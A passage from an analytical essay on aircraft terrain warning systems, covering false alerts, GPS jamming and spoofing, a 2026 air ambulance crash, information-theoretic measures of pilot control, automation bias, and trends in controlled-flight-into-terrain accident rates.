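| Manoeuvring close to terrain in visual flight | 12% |
| Altimeter set to height above the airport, without geometric altitude | 9% |
| Terrain data too coarse | 7% |
| Error in the terrain database | 5% |
| GPS anomaly | 3% |
| Error in the runway database | 3% |
| Premature descent, or flight toward terrain or an obstacle | 2% |
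| Altimeter error | 1% |
| Other | 1% |

Runways missing from the computer's database were the largest single cause of alerts. The computer relaxes its limits only near runways it has on file, so it can't distinguish a normal landing on any other runway from a descent into open country. IATA notes that runways were often missing because the airline had not installed the latest database, which Honeywell releases every 56 days.

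Map shift happens when the position in the flight management computer drifts from the aircraft's true position. The terrain computer then checks the path against the wrong piece of ground. It may warn of a mountain that is safely off to one side, or fail to warn of one straight ahead. Honeywell counted only alerts that sounded, so its breakdown doesn't show how often warnings were missed. Coarse terrain data can have similar effects on a smaller scale, because a wide grid blurs narrow valleys and ridges.

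About 85 percent of the alerts were false, caused by wrong, missing or mismatched data. Another 12 percent occurred while pilots were flying near terrain they could presumably see, and most of these were probably nuisance alerts. Only about 2 percent came from a premature descent or real flight toward terrain or an obstacle.

That last figure is a share of alerts. Because dangerous flights are rare, it can be tiny even if the system catches nearly all of them. The figure also reflects old equipment and neglected databases, but even without the alerts caused by missing runways, map shifts and the altimeter-setting problem, only about 6 percent of the remaining alerts would have involved real danger.

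The older modes also had data problems. Mode 4 warns of too little clearance for the aircraft's configuration, and Honeywell found that 57 percent of its alerts were false, mainly because of faulty radio altimeters. Closure-rate alerts improved with newer equipment, and 98 percent of them came from aircraft that had older software or lacked GPS or geometric altitude.

IATA recommended keeping the databases current and connecting GPS directly to the warning computer. This was sound advice on the evidence it had, since GPS anomalies caused only 3 percent of the look-ahead alerts and map shift caused more than four times as many. But the direct connection also made the warnings more dependent on GPS signals, which are weak and easy to disrupt.

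### Jamming and spoofing

Jamming drowns out satellite signals, so the receiver loses its position. Spoofing broadcasts counterfeit signals, which can make the receiver calculate a false position, altitude or time. Crews usually notice jamming quickly because equipment stops working, while a spoofed receiver may appear normal. Most deliberate interference comes from armed forces, often to ward off drones and missiles, but it also affects airliners.

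Thierry Oriol, a Boeing 777 pilot and union member, explained in AFP's *False GPS signal surge makes life hard for pilots* (2024) that an aircraft's systems compare false GPS data with their stored maps and can register an obstacle just ahead. *Electronic Warfare Spooks Airlines, Pilots and Air-Safety Officials* (Tong and Churchill, 2024) reports that this happened to Dan Carey, an American Airlines captain, in March 2024. The alarm sounded "pull up" as his 777 crossed Pakistan at 32,000 feet, far above any terrain.

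No mountain reaches 32,000 feet, so a false map position alone could not have set off that alarm. The computer must also have had the wrong altitude. Honeywell's design suggests one way this can happen. Its computer discards height estimates too far from the GPS height, which protects against a badly set altimeter. If the GPS height is false but appears precise, the same check could exclude the correct pressure altitude from the computer's blended altitude.

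EASA's *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* (2026), a bulletin from the European Union's aviation safety agency, describes false "pull up" alerts in cruise, descent, approach and landing. Some crews responded with steep climbs that they had not coordinated with controllers. Terrain warnings also take priority over traffic alerts in the cockpit, so a false alarm can send an aircraft through other traffic. The pilots made these climbs themselves, because the system only gives instructions, but a crew trained to obey "pull up" at once may still turn a false position into a manoeuvre.

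The alarm can also fail to sound. IATA's *GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) lists missing "pull up" calls as well as false ones. The problems can continue after the aircraft leaves the affected area. In a sample of about 370,000 flights, IATA found that receivers often took more than 30 minutes to recover.

Pilots and engineers had warned about this two years earlier. *Report of the 2024 GPS Spoofing Workgroup* (2024) collects the findings of 950 volunteers from across the industry, convened by OPSGROUP, a membership group for international flight operations. The volunteers named the degraded terrain warning as their greatest safety concern, and many feared that spoofing would undo decades of work to prevent CFIT. In the group's survey of almost 2,000 crew members, about 70 percent rated their concern about spoofing and flight safety as very high or extreme.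 Crew members who had encountered spoofing were probably more likely to respond, so this may overstate concern among pilots generally.

### How often it happens

OPSGROUP's volunteers estimated that spoofing affected about 1,500 flights a day by September 2024, five times the level in the first half of that year. The FAA counted reports instead, and the worldwide average was 900 a day in June 2025, according to *GNSS Interference* (2026), an article from FlightSafety, a pilot training company.

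European figures are far lower, but underreporting may explain the gap. RNT Foundation's *(Here to stay) Spoofing* (2026), in which a group that campaigns for backups to GPS summarizes an Aviation Week article, gives EASA's count as about 6,000 spoofing incidents in 2025, a quarter of them during approach. It also quotes an estimate that spoofing is 50 times more frequent than reports suggest. If that is right, the true number would be about 820 a day, close to the FAA's figure. The two figures may not cover the same airspace, though, so the match could be a coincidence.

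IATA's numbers are the most reliable because they come from recordings made on the aircraft and don't depend on crews filing reports. Its members' aircraft lost GPS 28 times per 1,000 flights in 2021, 40 times in 2023 and 56 times in 2024. The provisional rate for 2025 is 57, so the steep rise may have levelled off. These rates cover only lost signals, so they can miss spoofing, because a spoofed receiver can keep working while giving the wrong position. IATA was still developing a measure for spoofing in early 2026. None of these sources includes a count of false terrain alerts, so we can't tell from them how often spoofing leads to a "pull up" warning.

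### Whether to switch the alerts off

Many crews now inhibit the alerts. OPSGROUP's *GPS Spoofing Risk changes, grows* reports that false alerts are routine and sometimes sound hours after the spoofing. The 2024 *GPS Spoofing Crew Guidance* recommends inhibiting the look-ahead function to prevent false alerts at cruise altitude, but only if the crew has an approved procedure for it. In its plan for reducing CFIT, which draws on accidents up to 2021, IATA asks airlines to keep the equipment active at all times.

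At a normal cruising height there is no terrain to hit, so a crew loses very little by silencing the look-ahead alerts there. The risk is that the crew forgets to restore them before descending, or that the receiver still holds false data when they do. A crew that leaves the alerts off flies the approach with much the same protection as a late-1970s airliner, which had no look-ahead alerts.

Leaving the terrain map on with a false position may be worse in one respect than turning it off. Honeywell lowered the maximum height for closure-rate alerts on aircraft with a working terrain map. If the computer accepts a spoofed position as valid, that lower maximum presumably still applies even though the map is wrong.

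Official advice focuses on giving crews other ways to work out where they are. EASA recommends that crews check their position against non-satellite sources, follow the manufacturer's instructions for their aircraft, and train for both jamming and spoofing. It also wants airlines to have backup navigation equipment working before they fly into affected areas. IATA asks air traffic services to maintain a ground alarm that compares each aircraft's reported pressure altitude with the minimum safe altitude. This alarm doesn't need satellite height, so spoofing should not disable it in the same way. In *GPS Interference Testing* (2026), the U.S. Department of the Interior tells government crews to know the minimum safe altitudes along their route and to ask controllers for headings if GPS fails.

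Better equipment may help too. In Aviation Week's *Spoofing*, one company said the most effective defence was to combine several navigation sources, including inertial systems, which track position from the aircraft's own movements and can't be spoofed in the same way. Honeywell Aerospace advertises better protection against interference in its new Mark V-A unit but gives no test results.

### The 2026 air ambulance crash

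Shortly after midnight on 14 May 2026, a Beech C90 air ambulance flying from Roswell to Ruidoso, New Mexico, hit the Capitan Mountains. Two pilots and two flight nurses died. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2026) confirms that the US military was jamming GPS in the area and that the crew's flight briefing included a notice about it.

About eight minutes after takeoff, a controller told the pilots they were 1,000 feet above their assigned altitude. They replied that they had lost GPS and would need a heading. Air traffic control asked the military to stop jamming, and by 12:07 the aircraft's position broadcasts were returning to their normal rate. A minute later the crew reported they could see Ruidoso and could "go visual". The controller cleared them for a visual approach, and they turned left toward the town. The night was clear with no moon, and the mountains were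 between them and the airport.

At about 12:10 a supervisor told the military that it could resume jamming, and around the same time the aircraft began to descend. Five minutes later it struck the mountain at about 9,950 feet, some 230 feet below a radio station at the summit. Tracking data show that it climbed about 400 feet in the last 40 seconds.

The NTSB has not yet given a cause. Its report establishes that jamming was under way and that the crew lost GPS navigation, but not that either led them into the mountain. A direct link is less obvious because the crew chose the visual approach and turned toward the high ground while the jamming appears to have been off. The earlier disruption may still have mattered, since it had already changed their route and added to their work.

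The NTSB has not found that GPS jamming was a factor in the crash, but two accounts go further than the evidence so far. AOPA's *GPS jamming active when King Air struck mountain* (2026), from the main American association of private pilots and aircraft owners, calls the crash apparently the first fatal accident in which GPS interference was a factor. UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *NTSB Investigates GPS Jamming in New Mexico Plane Crash* (2026) describes the report as the first in which the NTSB has held jamming to be a factor.

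The report also doesn't mention a terrain warning system. The 2000 rule requires Class B equipment on a charter aircraft of this type if it has six to nine passenger seats, and the NTSB doesn't give this aircraft's seat count. If the aircraft had a unit that relied on GPS alone, jamming would probably have disabled the look-ahead alerts. The remaining Class B warnings cover fast descents and height lost after takeoff, and would probably not sound in an aircraft climbing gently toward a ridge.

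## How a warning adds to a pilot's control

A terrain warning gives the crew the chance to choose the right manoeuvre while it still works. It doesn't make the aircraft climb faster or turn more tightly, so the crew could fly the same manoeuvres without it. The crew of flight 514, for example, could have cleared the mountain but didn't know they needed to.

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They distinguish what a system can do from what it will do. One of their examples is a heater that is powerful enough for the room but set never to run at full power. An aircraft that can climb well but whose crew see no reason to climb is similar. Whether a warning adds to the pilot's control therefore depends on whether control is measured by possible actions or by likely results.

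### Measuring control by the available actions

In 2005 the researchers Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed a measure called empowerment. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, describe it as a measure of how much an agent can reliably and perceptibly influence the world. It relies on mutual information, which is the number of bits that knowing one thing tells you about another. Here the two things are the agent's action, A, and the state the agent senses afterwards, S. The mutual information depends on how often the agent picks each action, so the definition takes whichever mix of actions makes it largest:

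empowerment = maximum of I(A; S) over all ways of choosing A

If every action has one certain outcome, this reduces to the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable outcomes.

Suppose an aircraft in cloud is flying toward a ridge. The crew can either continue and hit the ridge or climb and clear it. There are two outcomes, so the crew's empowerment is log₂ 2, or 1 bit.

That calculation doesn't depend on what the crew know, because the definition assumes that the agent is free to take any action, whatever it would really do. A crew unaware of the ridge have 1 bit of empowerment, the same as a crew who can hear "pull up", so this simple form of empowerment captures none of the warning's benefit. The figure falls to zero only when the aircraft is so close that climbing no longer helps, because both actions then end in the same way.

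A later version of empowerment does take some account of knowledge. Suppose a crew in a valley must turn left or right, and there is high ground on one side but they don't know which. Either turn is safe half the time, so knowing their choice doesn't help predict the outcome, and their empowerment is zero. If a terrain display shows them which side is high, their empowerment rises to 1 bit. Salge and colleagues state a general rule that an agent's average empowerment never falls, and may rise, when it can tell its situations apart. But even this version assumes that the pilot makes perfect use of the display.

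In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, Touchette and Lloyd proved that each bit a controller gathers about a system lets it remove at most one more bit of uncertainty from that system than it could have removed without looking. The valley example reaches this limit, since one bit about the terrain turns an even chance of a crash into a certain escape. Touchette and Lloyd call this "a zero sum game", meaning that information is traded for order, not that a machine takes control from a person.

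### Measuring control by the outcomes within reach

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, start from goals instead. They wanted an objective for AI systems that would preserve people's power, and they objected that empowerment has no clear connection to getting what one wants. For each outcome a person might want, they ask how likely the person would be to attain it if they tried. To answer this, they use a model of how people behave, which can include ignorance and mistakes.

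If C is the chance of attaining a particular goal, the person's power in bits is:

power = log₂ (sum of C² over all the possible goals)

The full version also discounts goals that take longer to reach, which makes no real difference over a minute. The exponent can be any number above 1, and Heitzig and Potham suggest 2. Squaring favours reliable options, so an even chance of reaching a goal counts a quarter as much as a certainty. A person who can be sure of reaching any one of k goals has log₂ k bits, which puts the measure on the same scale as empowerment.

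In the ridge example, the possible outcomes are hitting the ridge and clearing it. No crew wants to hit it, but the measure covers anything a person might conceivably aim for, and a crew could hit the ridge just by continuing, so that outcome contributes 1 with or without a warning. The crew who don't know about the ridge want to stay clear of the ground but won't climb, so clearing it contributes 0, and their power is log₂ 1, or zero. A warning that always worked would raise their power to log₂ 2, or 1 bit, and one that worked half the time would raise it to log₂ 1.25, or about 0.32 bits. Empowerment in its simple form is 1 bit in all three cases.

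The two measures can diverge much more than this. In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) construct a case in which a person has four possible goals and three moves. One robot gives the person seven working switches that are irrelevant to the goals. The person then has 9 bits of empowerment but no chance of reaching any goal. Another robot freezes the switches and makes the goals reachable, which gives the person only 3.7 bits of empowerment but certain success. High attainment guarantees some empowerment, but the reverse is not true. Even across 50,000 random situations without useless switches, the average rank correlation between the two measures was only a moderate 0.58.

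For a terrain warning, the goal-based measure is better because it is close to what effective control has meant since flight 514. Its drawback is that someone has to estimate how crews actually behave, and errors in that estimate make the result less accurate.

### Three links in a chain

For a crew who would not otherwise notice the danger, the estimate breaks into three parts:

chance of avoiding the ground = chance the alert comes in time × chance the crew responds correctly × chance the aircraft can still clear

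The chance of success at each step assumes that the previous steps went right. The steps correspond closely to the loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention that Chin and colleagues consider necessary for control. Each step has failed in an accident. The Markair crew got no ground proximity warning. The crew of National flight 193 got a warning but chose too weak a response. The crew of American flight 965 responded at once, but the aircraft could not clear the mountain.

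The numbers in the table are invented to show how the chain behaves. The last column applies Heitzig and Potham's measure to the ridge example.

| Case | Alert in time | Crew responds correctly | Aircraft can clear | Chance of avoiding the ground | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 0 | – | – | 0 | 0 bits |
| Early equipment | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.18 bits |
| Early equipment, better training | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.24 bits |
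| Terrain map | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.64 bits |
| Terrain map, stronger climb | 0.95 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.66 bits |
| Terrain map, better training | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.83 bits |

The chance of avoiding the ground is limited by the less reliable of two steps, the alert and the crew's response. With the early equipment, the alert is less reliable. A crew that always responded perfectly would still avoid the ground only 45 percent of the time, while an alert that always came in time would raise the figure to 72 percent. With a terrain map, the crew's response is less reliable. Perfecting it would add about 19 percentage points, while perfecting the alert would add only about 4.

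The same improvement in training adds about 7 points with the early equipment and 14 with the terrain map. The pilot's skill therefore matters about twice as much with the more capable machine, whereas on the zero-sum view it should matter less. Whatever the exact numbers, training adds more when the equipment is more likely to give a timely alert, because the value of a better response is multiplied by the chance of that alert.

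In practice the links also affect one another. An earlier alert gives the crew more time to understand it and requires less climb performance from the aircraft. At Mount Illimani, a crew responding to a caution from a terrain map would have needed about a fifth of the climb rate required when a radio altimeter first detected the ground. But limits that trigger alerts sooner also produce more needless alarms. In an experiment reported in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, student pilots did a tracking task that resembled flying while an alarm helped them watch for other aircraft. As the alarm gave more false alerts, they complied with it less. Suppose a manufacturer widened the limits so that the alert came in time on 99 percent of dangerous flights instead of 95, and the chance of a correct response fell from 80 percent to 70. The chance of avoiding the ground would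 drop from 74 percent to 68.

### When a warning lowers control

The chain describes only flights in danger. A warning brings little benefit on other flights and may do harm, so a fair account has to include those flights too.

A false warning can do harm by provoking a dangerous manoeuvre, as the false stall warning did on the DC-9 that ran off the runway. A needless climb can also endanger another aircraft, whose crew had no say in it. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar effect in simulations of AI assistants, where helping one person often reduced a bystander's influence.

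The climb is most likely to happen when pilots obey a wrong alert without checking it. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes trials in which pilots flew a simulated trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco and received a false engine-fire message. Although the experimenters had reminded them before the flight of five other signs of an engine fire, virtually all of them shut the engine down.

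In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka measured both the benefits and the harms of a monitoring aid. Eighty students did a simplified flying task in which they had to respond to 100 events. Half of them had an aid that prompted them correctly on 88 events, stayed silent on six and gave the wrong instruction on six. Students with the aid averaged 88.67 correct responses, compared with 83.68 for those without it. But they missed an average of 2.44 of the six events on which the aid was silent, compared with 0.18 for students without it. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although Skitka had told them that the aid was fallible and the gauges were always accurate. On average they underrated the aid, estimating that it gave the right instruction about 82 percent of the time, when the true figure was 94 percent.

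Skitka's scores imply that students with the aid gave about 11 more correct responses on the events it handled properly and about 6 fewer on the rest. If those rates held, the aid would stop being useful once it mishandled roughly one event in five. That threshold is specific to a laboratory task in which every mistake counted the same.

Near the ground, failing to climb when the danger is real is far worse than climbing needlessly. Honeywell's breakdown of look-ahead and clearance floor alerts implies about 49 without real danger for every one with it. If crews climbed at every alert, and the climb always saved them when the danger was real, the system would do more good than harm as long as a crash was more than 49 times as bad as the average needless climb. That condition is easily met, because most needless climbs use some fuel and take a few minutes. It would fail only if something like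 one needless climb in 49 ended as badly as a crash.

Commands seem riskier than information when the machine is wrong. *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* describes an experiment in which 27 pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches in icing conditions. Nine had no aid, nine had a display of the aircraft's status and nine had a display of commands to follow. Both displays helped when they were accurate. When they were inaccurate, pilots did worse than those with no aid, especially if the display gave commands. The study recommends status displays in dangerous work unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

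The icing result is evidence against "pull up", since no terrain warning is perfectly reliable. It probably applies less strongly near the ground than in icing, because a terrain warning always calls for the same action and a needless climb usually takes the aircraft further from danger. Pilots also have less time to interpret a status display when a mountain is 30 seconds away. The icing result applies more directly at cruising height, where there is plenty of time and no terrain.

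Alarms and displays can also do harm by distracting pilots, so an alert during a difficult approach has to be important enough to justify the interruption. MITRE's *Lessons Lost* lists a Delta DC-9 that landed short of the runway at Boston in fog in July 1973, killing people aboard. The crew were preoccupied with questionable information from the flight director, an instrument that shows pilots how to steer. In the experiment with student pilots, flying performance improved as the students complied with fewer alerts, and some evidence suggested that the sounds themselves distracted them from flying.

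### Obeying an order and choosing a goal

Even a warning that passes all these tests may seem to leave the pilot little to decide, because airlines drill pilots to climb at once when they hear "pull up". A pilot who climbs on command looks a lot like the mere connecting part that Bainbridge described.

People can choose a goal without choosing each movement that serves it. Chin and colleagues give the example of a shepherd who controls a flock with the help of a dog but doesn't control every sheep. They also discuss what the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci calls the "control paradox": people may have to give up some control at a lower level to keep it at a higher one. A pilot who stops to weigh a warning to pull up keeps control of the next few movements but may lose control of where the flight ends.

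An incident in Romania shows the two levels. On 2 December 2025, an Airbus A319 was approaching Bacau when its GPS receivers failed several times. BEA's *Serious incident to the Airbus A319 registered YR-URS operated by Dan Air*, a preliminary notice from the French accident investigators, puts the aircraft about four nautical miles to the right of the radio beam that marks the runway's centreline, although its navigation system was indicating high accuracy. *Effects of Manipulated GNSS* (2025), from the international pilots' federation IFALPA, says this can happen because some navigation systems accept false satellite data even when their inertial and radio positions are still good. The crew were trying to get back on the beam when the terrain alert sounded. They climbed to about 11,000 feet, asked the controller for headings and landed on the intended runway. The alert interrupted their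 manoeuvre, but they still achieved their goal of landing at Bacau.

Having fewer options can increase a person's power on Heitzig and Potham's measure. They find that when someone chooses imperfectly from a menu of goals, power rises as the menu grows, then falls as mistakes multiply. With their suggested exponent, a person who would pick the right one of two options nine times in ten has the most power with a menu of about eight. A person who would pick correctly only three times in four has the most power with a menu of two. Choosing a goal is different from choosing a manoeuvre, so this result is only suggestive. But one clear instruction is more likely than a full list of possibilities to help a tired crew in cloud with half a minute to act.

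All of this assumes that the order serves the pilot's own goal. It nearly always does in open country, because no crew wants to hit a hill. But when a crew is landing on a runway that is missing from the database, the order conflicts with their goal. The pilot needs to be able to refuse it, and has the authority to do so. The American Airlines captain who heard "pull up" at 32,000 feet recognized the alarm as false, and told Tong and Churchill that it "was concerning, but it wasn't startling".

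Not every airline leaves that judgment to the pilot. A manager at a European airline, quoted in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, said that crews quickly see when an alarm is false but that the airline still asks them to fly the emergency manoeuvre and analyse the alarm afterwards. If the alarm sounds again and they have found no danger, they switch it off. The objection is partly right about this policy, because the pilot has lost a decision, but the airline now makes that decision and the warning system has no more authority than before.

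The right to refuse an order may also give pilots less control in practice than in principle. Skitka's students were free to ignore the aid and had accurate gauges, but they still followed most of its wrong instructions. A crew descending through cloud with a doubtful GPS position cannot rule out terrain at once, as a captain at cruising height can, and if they refuse a genuine alarm they may have no time to change their minds.

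## How far accidents fell and how much the warnings explain

Airline crews fly into the ground far less often than they did in the 1960s. The size of the decline is uncertain because nobody has counted these crashes the same way over the whole period. Some counts cover only large jets, others only scheduled flights or a single country. The warnings' share of the decline is even harder to determine, because airlines also gained better radar coverage, landing aids, cockpit displays and training over the same years.

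### Sixty years of accident rates

The two early rates, Flight Safety Australia's 1.5 crashes per million departures and the FAA's one in three million flights, are an unreliable baseline. The Dutch study of 156 fatal accidents between 1988 and 1994, Khatwa and Roelen's *Controlled flight into terrain (CFIT) accidents* (1997), provides a more reliable one. It puts the worldwide rate for scheduled services by major airlines at 0.24 per million flights.

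For later years, Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) covers accidents to jets over 60,000 pounds, except those built in China and the former Soviet Union. An earlier edition, cited by Werfelman (2018), listed 13 CFIT accidents with 600 deaths on board between 2008 and 2017. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) gives 23.3 million jet flights in 2005 and 30.7 million in 2015. If traffic grew steadily, jets made about 290 million flights from 2008 to 2017, which works out to about one CFIT accident per 22 million flights. This rate is rough because the two manufacturers count slightly different fleets.

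Both leave out turboprops. Young cites an IATA count of 42 fatal CFIT accidents, with 892 deaths, among aircraft above about 12,500 pounds in the same ten years. If IATA and Boeing classify accidents the same way, at least 29 of the 42 involved aircraft outside Boeing's record.

IATA counted no CFIT accidents in 2024. For 2025, IATA (2026) reports one fatal CFIT accident, which killed 48 people. Asian Aviation's *IATA* (2026) reports 37.9 million flights in 2024 and 38.7 million in 2025.

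| Period | Flights covered | CFIT accidents per million flights | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s | Scheduled airlines | 1.5 | Flight Safety Australia |
| Not stated | Not stated | 0.33 | FAA |
| 1988–1994 | Scheduled flights by major airlines | 0.24 (fatal only) | Khatwa and Roelen |
| 2008–2017 | Large jets | about 0.045 | Boeing's accidents, Airbus' flights |
| 2024–2025 | Commercial jets and turboprops | about 0.013 | IATA |

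From the 1960s to 2008–2017, the rate fell by a factor of about 33, or about seven if the FAA's starting figure is better. The last row is based on one accident in two years. Chance alone could produce that count even if the underlying rate were as high as 0.07, so the row doesn't show that airlines have improved since 2017.

Some accidents may also go uncounted because investigations are missing. Asian Aviation reports that states completed only 63 percent of the accident reports they owed for 2019 to 2023, and African states only 19 percent. In a 2025 presentation on CFIT, IATA said it could not classify eight accidents, 24 percent of the total, because it had too little data.

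Honeywell, which makes these warning systems, claims the rate fell from one accident in three million flights to fewer than one in 20 million. The starting rate is the same as the FAA's, which is undated, but the later rate is close to the one in 22 million calculated above from other companies' data.

Airbus data show a similar fall. *Aviation Safety*, an article from ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, uses them to report that the CFIT rate fell by a factor of seven between 1998 and 2017. Airbus now averages its rates over ten years because a single year can be misleading. If it did so then, the comparison is between 1989–1998 and 2008–2017, and airlines had hardly any terrain maps in the earlier decade. The rate in the table fell from 0.24 to 0.045, a factor of about five, which is reasonably close to seven.

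### The 95 percent estimate

Before the FAA required terrain maps, it asked the Volpe National Transportation Systems Center, a US Department of Transportation research centre, how many crashes the warnings could have prevented. One of Volpe's two studies covered 44 accidents involving private and corporate turbine aircraft between 1985 and 1995. The analysts used the geometry of the flight path and the terrain to work out what warning each type of equipment would have given.

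They concluded that GPWS could have prevented 33 of the 44 crashes and saved 96 lives, while EGPWS could have prevented 42 crashes, or 95 percent, and saved 126 lives. According to the FAA, the comparison used the most advanced GPWS, although many aircraft still carried older units with a history of nuisance and false alerts. The estimate may therefore understate how much a terrain map would have added on those aircraft.

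When the FAA proposed its rule in 1998, aviation groups disputed these figures on several grounds. The Regional Airline Association stressed that only nine of the 44 crashes would have required EGPWS to prevent. The study assumed that GPWS would have been less sensitive in six of those nine because the crews had set the gear and flaps for landing. The association replied that regional crews don't set landing flaps until they see the airfield, and it wanted the analysts to work through these six cases in full.

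The National Business Aviation Association (NBAA) reviewed the same years and found only six accidents that might count as CFIT. It attributed most of the others to causes such as deliberate descents below the minimum altitude and pilots flying by sight into cloud. The FAA answered that no accident has a single cause and that these crashes met its definition. The FAA was right on that narrow point, because a warning can save a crew without correcting the mistake that put them in danger. But a pilot who goes below the minimum on purpose may dismiss the alarm as expected.

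AOPA, the private pilots' association, raised the most damaging objection. It said that "little is known about crew procedures, their mental state", or whether the crews would have acted quickly and accurately enough once they heard the alarm. The FAA replied that the caution would have given them time to analyse the situation, and that the "pull up" warning would then have let them climb. This establishes that the crews would have had an opportunity to climb, but not how many would have taken it.

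The 95 percent figure is best read as an upper limit. If four crews in five had responded correctly, EGPWS would have prevented about 34 of the 44 crashes, or 76 percent. If half had, it would have prevented 21. Accident records don't show how often crews respond correctly, because they leave out the crews who heard the alarm, climbed and landed safely.

One commenter argued that the rule was not justified for turboprops with six to nine seats because the equipment would avert only 2.3 accidents per million flight hours. That is a very high number by airline standards. The major airlines' rate of 0.24 per million flights would be about 0.1 per million hours, based on the average of about 2.4 hours per flight in Boeing's 2025 totals.

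### Aircraft with and without the warnings

Real fleets should offer a better test than reconstructions. The most quoted comparison is from the Dutch study by Khatwa and Roelen. They could establish whether GPWS was fitted for 108 of the 156 accident aircraft, and 81 of those (75 percent) did not have it.

We can't judge GPWS's effectiveness from the percentage unless we also know how many flights lacked it. If 75 percent of all flights lacked it, equipped aircraft crashed at the same rate as the others. If half lacked it, the risk without GPWS was three times as high, and if a quarter lacked it, nine times as high. Khatwa and Roelen wanted to calculate such risks but could not get the data on ordinary flights. Their sample also included a disproportionate number of small American operators, because their accident records were easier to obtain.

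The equipped aircraft were also unrepresentative of aviation as a whole, since at least 22 of the 27 belonged to major airlines. Major airlines had 36 accidents in the sample, so most of their accident aircraft had a GPWS, though often an old one. Of the 27 units, 21 were of the two earliest types, and nine gave no alert, six of them on nonprecision approaches. In large airlines' accidents, the problem was more often a late or absent warning, or a crew that did not act on one, than a missing GPWS.

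In *An Analysis of Controlled-flight-into-terrain (CFIT) Accidents*, a fuller version of the study, Khatwa and Roelen (1996) broke down the major airlines' rates by region. They found 0.70 accidents per million scheduled flights in Africa, 0.63 in South America, 0.57 in Asia and the Pacific, 0.27 in Europe, and none in North America or the Middle East. International flights had 3.8 times the rate of domestic ones, even though ICAO's equipment standard applied only to international flights. Many domestic flights were American, and American rules required GPWS on those too, so the higher international rate is not evidence that GPWS caused crashes. But differences this large suggest that where an airline flew mattered a great deal, regardless of its cockpit equipment.

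The record of American turboprops supports a benefit from GPWS, but the size of that benefit is unknown. These aircraft seem to offer a cleaner comparison because the 1992 rule required GPWS on commuter and charter aircraft that had previously flown without it. AlliedSignal, which made the equipment, told the FAA that the risk of CFIT had fallen by a factor of 20 to 30. Such a precise claim is hard to believe. Khatwa and Roelen counted an average of 2.7 fatal CFIT accidents a year among US regional airlines between 1988 and 1994. Cutting that rate by a factor of 20 to 30 would leave one accident every seven to eleven years, and the rule was only about six years old. In the same document as AlliedSignal's claim, the FAA wrote that a "significant number" of CFIT accidents still involved American turboprops with GPWS. Neither AlliedSignal nor the FAA gave a count.

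Warning systems with terrain maps had a better early record. Potter (2006), in *Implementation of Terrain Awareness and Warning System (TAWS)*, reported for the FAA that no US-registered aeroplane with the equipment had ever had a CFIT accident, and that, unofficially, the agency's investigators knew of none anywhere in the world.

Potter's clean record was weak evidence for large American airlines, since Khatwa and Roelen had already found no such accidents on their scheduled flights in the GPWS years. It means more for private and corporate aircraft. Volpe's 44 crashes average about four a year, so at that rate we would expect four or five in the 14 months between the FAA's final deadline for installing the equipment and Potter's report. If the equipment did nothing, the chance of seeing none would be about 1 percent. If it prevented three-quarters of crashes, the chance would be about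 31 percent, and if it prevented 95 percent, about 79 percent. The record therefore makes it very unlikely that the equipment did nothing, but doesn't show whether it prevented most crashes or nearly all of them.

### Other reasons for the fall

The steepest recorded drop came just after the first American rule. Porter and Loomis counted 17 CFIT accidents between 1971 and 1975 and two between 1976 and 1980, including all accidents to US airliners and those to other airliners in the United States. They put the probability of such a drop happening by coincidence at less than seven in a million. In one of the two later accidents, the GPWS sounded and the crew ignored it.

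Their figure matches a calculation that takes 17 as the exact number of accidents to expect in the later period. But 17 was partly due to chance, and the government acted because the early 1970s had been unusually bad. If we allow for chance in both periods and assume the same number of flights in each, the probability is about one in 2,700. The improvement was almost certainly real, but GPWS was not the only thing that changed.

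In the same years, American controllers got a ground radar alarm system called the minimum safe altitude warning, which checks the altitudes that aircraft report. Porter and Loomis found 18 incidents in which an automatic system gave the first sign of danger. GPWS did so in ten and the ground alarm in eight. They judged that six of the 18, three for each system, would probably have ended in disaster without the warning.

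In one of the ground alarm's successes, an airliner on a night approach in poor weather descended rapidly from 1,700 feet to 600 about eight and a half miles from the runway. It was still descending when the controller's alarm sounded. The crew had apparently mistaken one navigation point for another, and they climbed back to 1,700 feet after the tower warned them.

In another incident, a GPWS detected an error that the ground alarm would probably have missed. A crew following radar headings at an assigned 11,000 feet heard "pull up" and saw the radio altimeter fall quickly past 2,500 feet. The reading reached 800 feet before their climb took effect. Low air pressure had put the aircraft 1,400 feet below its indicated altitude, and the ground alarm depends on the same pressure reading.

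These reports were voluntary, so the even split is only a rough guide. Still, GPWS should not get all the credit for the fall from 17 accidents to two.

Khatwa and Roelen cite an earlier study of approach and landing accidents, which found that a nonprecision approach carried about five times the risk of one with height guidance. A lack of approach radar tripled the risk. These figures cover more than CFIT, but we can use them to test how much of the sevenfold fall better landing aids at airports could explain.

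Suppose that in the 1990s 20 percent of approaches were nonprecision and 20 percent lacked radar, and that airports had fixed both problems everywhere by 2017. If the two risks multiply, the accident rate would have fallen by a factor of 2.5. If both shares were 40 percent, it would have fallen by a factor of 4.7. These shares are invented, and assuming a complete fix is generous, but something else would still have to account for a further factor of 1.5 to 2.8. Changes at airports could plausibly explain half the improvement or more, but probably not all of it.

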